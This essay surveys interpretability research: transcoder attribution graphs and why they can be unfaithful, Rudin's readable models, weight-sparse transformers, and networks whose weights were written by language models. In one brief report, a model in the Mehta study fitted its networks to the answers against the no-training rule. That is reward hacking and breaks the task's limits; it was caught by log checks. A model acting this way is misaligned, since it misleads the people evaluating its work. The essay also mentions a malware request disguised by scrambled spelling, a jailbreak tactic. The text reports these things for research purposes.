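Addition is a better subject, because researchers can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph contains several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, leading from features for the rough size of each number to a feature for sums of around 92. Another uses only the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. A further path has intermediate precision. Together, the size estimate and the last digit identify the answer. If the estimate narrows it down to the numbers from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

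When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the paths in the graph don't work that way. A model can learn to add by predicting text that contains sums, and learn to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing in that training requires the explanation to match how the model adds.

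Interventions on the model mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to itself in the last column. The path for the size of the answer hardly changed. But when they suppressed the features for 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 we would expect from adding 6 to itself. They advise against reading too much into such numbers.

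The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A sharper test would replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. A model that carries should then answer 83, since 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry, while a model that estimates the size separately should answer 93.

The model has a feature for one pair of digits, rather than a general feature for "the sum ends in 5", because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. Each number contributes separately to a feature's total input, and the feature is active when that total is positive. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two totals add up to a positive number. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so their totals add up to the same number. At least one of them must be positive, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore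 needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations, like a small addition table.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The researchers hadn't designed the feature to do this, so it is probably a real part of how the model adds rather than an artifact of how the transcoder represents written sums.

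Labeling the feature correctly was harder. Judging only by the texts that activated it, the researchers first thought it represented sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could plot its activity for all 10,000 sums. Researchers can't make such a plot for a feature that seems to represent, say, one of many kinds of refusal.

These features may not be the only way to describe the calculation. At about the same time, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, much like the small networks that do clock arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are broadly compatible, but acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

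### How a good copy can be unfaithful

A transcoder has to reproduce the activity of every MLP, a stricter requirement than reproducing the final output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can meet this requirement and still work differently from the original. Olah, who also worked on circuit tracing, calls the note very preliminary, but its example is simple enough to check.

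The original is a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Olah trained transcoders to copy it, and they normally learned to treat each number separately, as the layer does. He then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature, absent from the layer itself, that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once.

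We can see why with a version made by hand. The layer's inputs are three numbers, x, y and z, none of them negative, so the layer copies them. Our substitute has one feature with activity x + y + z − 2, which it adds to all three outputs. It also has one feature for each output, with activities x − y − z, y − x − z and z − x − y. Any feature whose activity would be negative is off.

| Input | Original's output | Substitute's output | Active features in the substitute |
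|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The substitute makes no errors when the input is the repeated list or has only one number above zero. The penalty favours it because it needs only one active feature for the repeated list, whereas treating the numbers separately would take three. Its error appears when we try the unfamiliar input in the last row.

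Changing the input slightly would also have exposed it. If we raise the first number of the repeated list to 1.1, the original changes only its first output, but the substitute changes all three. Olah therefore tried also training the transcoder's outputs to respond to small changes in the input as the original's do. This removed the memorised feature in his example, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

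Testing a substitute on unfamiliar inputs can't always reveal that it computes its answers differently from the network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses a small network with four on-off inputs. The network outputs yes if exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder instead learned a feature for each of the four input combinations that should produce a yes, and these features wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. It gave the correct answer for all 16 possible inputs.

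The transcoder reproduced the results of the first layer's checks but didn't use them to reach the answer. Erasing those results before they reached the second layer would change the original model's answer but not the transcoder's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition of explanatory faithfulness compares the activity at each layer, so this transcoder would pass. They also argue more broadly that an explanation should hold up under interventions, and the transcoder would fail that test.

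The penalty on active features encourages this kind of shortcut. It depends on the combined strength of all the patterns a feature writes, which is the square root of the sum of their squared strengths. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined strength of √4, or 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total of 4. Skipping the intermediate steps therefore reduces the penalty.

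The cross-layer design also makes the graphs easier to read, which is one reason Ameisen and colleagues chose it. In one of their examples, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. They acknowledge that the shorter graph can hide steps the model really takes, so the graph's clarity is not evidence that it includes every step.

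The same problem may affect real language models. The ICML paper compared the two designs on Google's Gemma 2 as it recited a standard software licence. The model seemed to use general knowledge about lists of verbs, plus some memorised details, when analysed with a transcoder for each layer, but only memory when analysed with a cross-layer transcoder. The two accounts can't both be complete, but the comparison can't establish which is wrong because nobody knows the true circuit.

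### Testing the surrogate on the original

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs more generally by switching off features in the original model. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the corrected surrogate and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the changes came to differ more than their directions.

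Larger transcoders reproduced the original's outputs better, but by this test they were, if anything, slightly less faithful. If that pattern holds, researchers can't rely on scale alone to make surrogates trustworthy, and an improvement in the 50% figure would be weak evidence that the graphs are right.

Some of the checks on individual graphs are also weaker than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by large amounts, and chose the range of layers where the change had the biggest effect. Their procedure guarantees that some effects inside the model will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

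Unusual prompts are a particular weakness. In one case, someone had disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and random capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The error nodes made this failure visible, but other methods of simplification can fail less obviously. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and then simplified them. The simplified versions imitated the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones.

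This matters because people often want an explanation so they can predict what a model will do in untested situations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for models whose connection strengths are public, so more researchers can now look for such failures.

### Sullivan on the link between model and target

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that our understanding of a phenomenon is limited more by a lack of evidence connecting a model to that phenomenon than by the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

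Two of her examples are networks that classify photographs. One identifies skin cancer. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding of that relationship even though nobody can follow its calculations. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features, but the network might have picked up on grooming or on how people pose. It is about as opaque as the first network, but we learn much less from it because there is little independent evidence for the suggested connection.

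The networks Sullivan discusses are models of something else in the world. When the network is itself the target, the straightforward explanation seems to be a counterexample to her view. It is just a record of what the network did, so there is no uncertainty about its link to the network. The obstacle to understanding it is opacity, because it is far too long for anyone to follow. She could reply that a complete record isn't a model, since it repeats the target without simplifying it.

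Building a surrogate replaces opacity with link uncertainty. We can read an attribution graph, but we then need evidence that the original model works as the graph describes, so Sullivan's point applies fully to the graph. Making the features easier to label or the diagrams tidier doesn't provide that evidence.

Interventions on the original model strengthen an explanation drawn from its substitute, but mainly for the behavior tested. The interventions on 36 + 59 and the journal citation support one account of how Haiku adds, but they provide almost no evidence that the graph for a disguised request is right.

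Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, use a triangle to separate the links between a network, our interpretation of it, and reality. The network is accurate if its behaviour fits reality. An interpretation is faithful if it captures the network's mechanism, and correct if its structure matches that of reality. The model's answer to 36 + 59 is accurate, and the schoolbook account is a correct description of arithmetic, but that account apparently isn't faithful to the model. Checking it only against the rules of addition wouldn't reveal this.

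When we explain a language model through a readable surrogate, we always have to test whether the surrogate is faithful to the model. If the language model is itself readable from the start, there is no surrogate to test.

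## Models built to be readable

People need a surrogate only because the model they use is hard to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and banks should usually use a readable model from the start.

One of Rudin's reasons is that surrogates can be unfaithful. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple equation to COMPAS scores, found that the equation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an equation that uses race could imitate a score that uses only the other two. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not use race beyond those correlations, but nobody outside the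 company can inspect it to check.

### Three rules and a secret score

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS fits on an index card:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

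A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds another rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the predictions. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list of rules made false alarms and missed arrests about as often as COMPAS did.

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The rule list uses only three facts that need checking, and anyone can dispute its rules. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences, and a judge who finds that absurd can see which rule produced each prediction.

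Comparing the rule list with COMPAS shows that courts gain little accuracy from COMPAS, which its company keeps secret. It doesn't show that three rules can match a complicated trained model, because COMPAS isn't a trained network. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it.

Her other cases are closer to that. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

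### Why a simple model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models are about equally accurate. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the best model's error. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

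Suppose we predict arrests from age alone, and the most accurate cutoff is 24.37 years. If every cutoff from 22.8 to 26.1 is nearly as accurate, we can use 23, 24, 25 or 26 instead. Any range longer than a year contains a whole number, so we know such a cutoff exists before we look for it. But if only cutoffs from 24.2 to 24.6 are nearly as accurate, no whole number will do. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves more general results of this kind. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, then a large enough set of good models has to include simple ones.

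Rudin's later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. Whether someone is arrested depends partly on luck, so the data can't distinguish a cutoff of 24 from one of 24.37. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb that a set is probably large if several very different algorithms are about equally accurate.

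The proof only works if a simple model is always nearby. That is clearly true of whole numbers and cutoffs, but we have no comparable reason to expect a readable model close to every network that writes computer programs. Rudin accepts that finding simple models is often computationally difficult and takes more expert time than training a black box, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

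Equally accurate models can also make very different predictions about the same people. If two models are each right about 65 people in 100, their predictions may differ for as many as 70 of the 100. Rudin sees this variety as an opportunity because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but the choice could determine whether a defendant is released.

Rudin's claim that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones has held up best for tables of noisy data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) still defends it, using a competition dataset whose organisers had believed that no readable model would be accurate. But Rudin and her collaborators did much of this later work, so it isn't independent support. For photographs, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of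 training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The comparison is easy to follow, but the earlier layers that determine what looks similar are still ordinary trained layers.

Rudin claims only that a simple model can be accurate enough to use. She does not use the argument from convenience, and she explicitly declines to argue that nature is simple. The Rashomon effect is a reason not to claim more, since models that predict arrests equally well may imply different explanations of why people are arrested.

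### Networks with very few connections

A short list of rules can't continue a computer program, so researchers who want a readable language model have to make the network itself simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. The networks start with all their connections. After each training step, the training code sets all but the strongest connections in each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training continues. In the sparsest networks, about 1 connection in 1,000 remains.

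To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network has to choose between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program looks for the smallest set of units that gives the right answer a probability of about 86% while every other unit is held at its average activity. The size of this circuit is the number of surviving connections between its units. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

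The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value.

Another circuit controls whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside a list, with two opening brackets in 10 tokens, has an average of 0.2, so the network correctly closes it with two brackets. If the text is 20 tokens long, the average falls to 0.1 and the network uses only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the complete network. Ordinary networks of similar ability made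 the same mistake, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they also take an average.

A sparse network is easier to read, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary network of the same ability. For a network of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of surviving connections has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of surviving connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to match the best ordinary ones.

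They therefore tried to use a sparse network to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse network alongside the ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one network to the other. Training also required the ordinary network to keep predicting well when some of its activity came from the sparse one. They then gave both networks a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the activity of the sparse network's unit for the type of mark, and translated that change into the ordinary network. The ordinary network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. The evidence is two tests on four-layer networks, and a sparse network used this way is a surrogate for the ordinary one, so it has to pass the same checks as any other surrogate.

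### A readable network and a misleading circuit

A circuit can misdescribe even the network it comes from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the sparse training on simple stories and found that the circuits were usually smaller than in ordinary networks. He then searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task: following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". About 30 units could do it with more than 95% accuracy, although the network had never learned this rule. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10.

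Drori also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In his examples, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second name. Only the first method works when both people are men. The complete network gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on sentences about two men, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet the search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

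He blames the method of finding circuits, not the sparse training. He also usually set the deleted units to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises a similar concern in its title. Explaining the connections one at a time avoids deleting anything, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this works for many more of the surviving connections than of those in ordinary networks.

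### Weights written by a language model

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts chose every connection of their small networks by hand. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues used a language model to do this. It receives a description of a task and a file that defines a small transformer, and writes code that sets the transformer's connections. A fixed program tests the result on 200 examples and reports the accuracy. The language model then revises its code, and the process repeats for 30 to 50 rounds. The language model may not use any training and is told to choose connections that a person can understand.

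The rules relied partly on trust, since nothing physically prevented the language model from training the network. Mehta and colleagues therefore had another language model check the logs, and they reran the code on altered data to see whether the connections changed. With these checks, they found a run in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had fitted its networks to the answers.

With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 tasks with known methods, such as multiplication, sorting and finding prime factors, produced networks that got 2,000 new examples right. The smallest network to get every visible example right typically had 166 adjustable numbers. The four language tasks were harder. The best networks did fairly well at sorting questions into six types (87%), judging whether film reviews were positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did worse at recognising paraphrases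 than always giving the most common answer would. The network for film reviews checks for 1,515 word patterns and reverses the effect of a positive pattern when it follows a word such as "not".

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the networks were understandable by asking Opus to describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh copy of Opus then rebuilt each network from its description. The rebuilt networks got every answer right on the 13 tasks and lost about 1.4 percentage points on the language tasks.

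Opus scored 100% on those tasks even without a description, so the perfect scores aren't evidence that the descriptions worked. The networks' sizes are better evidence. Networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many adjustable numbers as the originals, while those built without one had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks' mistakes were also more like the originals' (a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.51 without a description). So the descriptions convey much of the design to another copy of Opus, but it isn't clear whether a person could use them.

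### Two networks for the greatest common divisor

One of the tasks is to find the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers, the largest number that divides both. If a number divides A and B, it also divides the difference between them. So we can replace A with the difference and B with the smaller of the two, and repeat until B is 0:

(84, 36) → (48, 36) → (12, 36) → (24, 12) → (12, 12) → (0, 12) → (12, 0)

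The answer is 12. One of Opus's networks does this with a block of three units, repeated 1,000 times. We can do the job with these three:

u₁ = A − B, or 0 if that is negative

u₂ = B − A, or 0 if that is negative

u₃ = A

The new A is u₁ + u₂, and the new B is u₃ − u₁. For 84 and 36, the units output 48, 0 and 84, so the new A is 48 + 0 = 48 and the new B is 84 − 48 = 36.

We can also work out why the block repeats 1,000 times. The slowest three-digit pair is 999 and 1, which takes 998 rounds to reach (1, 1) and two more to reach (1, 0). If someone widened the network to accept 5,000 and 1, it would stop at (4,000, 1), long before reaching the answer. We know without running the network that this would happen and that more rounds would fix it.

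Opus's most compact network for the task is harder to follow. It has 12 rounds of four steps, which replace A with its distance from the nearest multiple of 64B, then 16B, then 4B, then B. The last step of each round also swaps the two numbers. If A is 84 and B is 36, the first two steps leave A at 84. The third changes it to 60, because the nearest multiple of 4B is 144, and the fourth changes it to 12, because the nearest multiple of B is 72. After the swap, the pair is (36, 12), and one more round gives (12, 0).

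This network needs far fewer rounds, but most people would find the first one much easier to understand. Mehta and colleagues told the language model that the number of parameters can help as a proxy for readability, although the real criterion was understandable structure. Here, parameter count and understandable structure favour different networks.

Neither network shows how a trained one finds common divisors. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million. Their answers fit a list of divisors that grows during training, and each answer is the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list contains numbers such as 2, 4, 5 and 10, which are easy to recognise from the last digits. The network therefore gives 4 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36. In base 30, where divisibility by 3 also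 shows in the last digit, it would give the correct answer, 12, which Euclid's method gives in any base.

Charton worked out his list from the networks' answers, so it doesn't explain how they compute them. But it is enough to rule out that they were using Euclid's method. Someone who had looked only at the handwritten networks would have had no reason to expect a mistake on 84 and 36.

### Visual cortex in 865 lines

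Mehta and colleagues used the same approach to predict brain activity. In the largest of these experiments, Gemini 4 Carbon, a language model from Google, wrote a program that turns a photograph into a list of features. The evaluator then fitted a weighted sum of the features to the activity of each small piece of visual cortex, recorded in five people as they looked at photographs. After 600 rounds, the program had 865 lines and calculated 9,996 features in 14 ways. Some respond to edges at different angles, others to colour contrast, and others to how sharply a contour bends.

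They tested the new features on four people from another dataset, fitting new weighted sums, and compared the features with seven older readable models and with AlexNet, a trained image-recognition network from 2012. In the early visual areas, the new features' predictions had a correlation of 0.443 with the measured activity, compared with 0.400 for the best older model. They were about as good as AlexNet's predictions. In later areas, which respond to things such as faces and places, the new features scored 0.317, the best older model 0.256, all seven older models together 0.283, and AlexNet 0.391.

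The language model closed the gap with AlexNet in the early areas but not in the later ones. Mehta and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a lack of depth, because the program's features take only one or two steps to calculate and nobody knows how to write a deep hierarchy by hand.

The features are readable, but the model has nearly 10,000 fitted weights for each piece of cortex, and these are much harder to interpret. Features that describe the local shape of a surface account for 38% of the prediction in V1. Yet when Mehta and colleagues removed them and fitted the weights again, the squared correlation fell by only 1.5%, because other features could make almost the same predictions. In V1, 96% of the prediction isn't unique to any one of the 14 calculations. We therefore can't conclude that V1 computes the shapes of surfaces.

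The search would have returned a readable program whatever the brain was like, because the rules required one, so the program's readability is not evidence that the visual cortex is readable. Mehta and colleagues say that the language models combine existing ideas, such as edge detectors from textbooks, and don't invent new ones. If the brain uses a method that nobody has thought of, this search is unlikely to find it.

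Readability did expose a mistake in another experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.7 predicted the brain activity of someone listening to stories. Its score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, well above the 0.079 scored using features from the language model GPT-2 XL. The new features recorded how far into the story each word came, rather than anything about meaning. This helped because brain scans start abnormally high and end abnormally low. On new stories, with a minute removed from each end of the scan, the version from after the jump scored 0.023, while the version from before it scored 0.030. Someone who saw only the original score could have mistaken the jump for a discovery about language.

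### Which model stays in use

We can explain a readable model's output by reading the model. If a court uses the three-rule list, a defendant who asks how it reached its prediction can get a true and complete answer. For one defendant, that answer might be "you are 22 and have two prior offences". If a calculator contains one of the handwritten networks, we can explain its answers just as completely. We still have to check that a readable model is accurate, and reading the court's model won't tell us why young people with two offences are often arrested again.

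A readable model can hide an opaque model's faults if the opaque model stays in use. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine. Suppose a hospital keeps such a network and adds a readable model that uses only signs of disease in the lungs. If the sickest patients get portable X-rays, the two models could agree on almost every patient. The readable model would then make the network look sensible and hide its fault, which would show up only when the hospital bought new machines. Covering up the word in the images could reveal the fault earlier.

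Mehta and colleagues suggest that language models could write readable approximations of trained networks. An approximation would have to be faithful to the network only if people used it to explain the network rather than to replace it.

We can't replace a brain with a readable model, so a model meant to explain the visual cortex has to be faithful as well as accurate. Mehta and colleagues made one test of this possible by using their program to generate images that should strongly excite particular areas, including a skin-coloured blob for an area that responds to faces. The predicted responses are 6 to 10 standard deviations above the average, while the best photographs reach about 2.5. If experimenters showed these images to new people in a scanner, a weak response would show that the program mispredicts what excites the area, even though it predicts the response to ordinary photographs.
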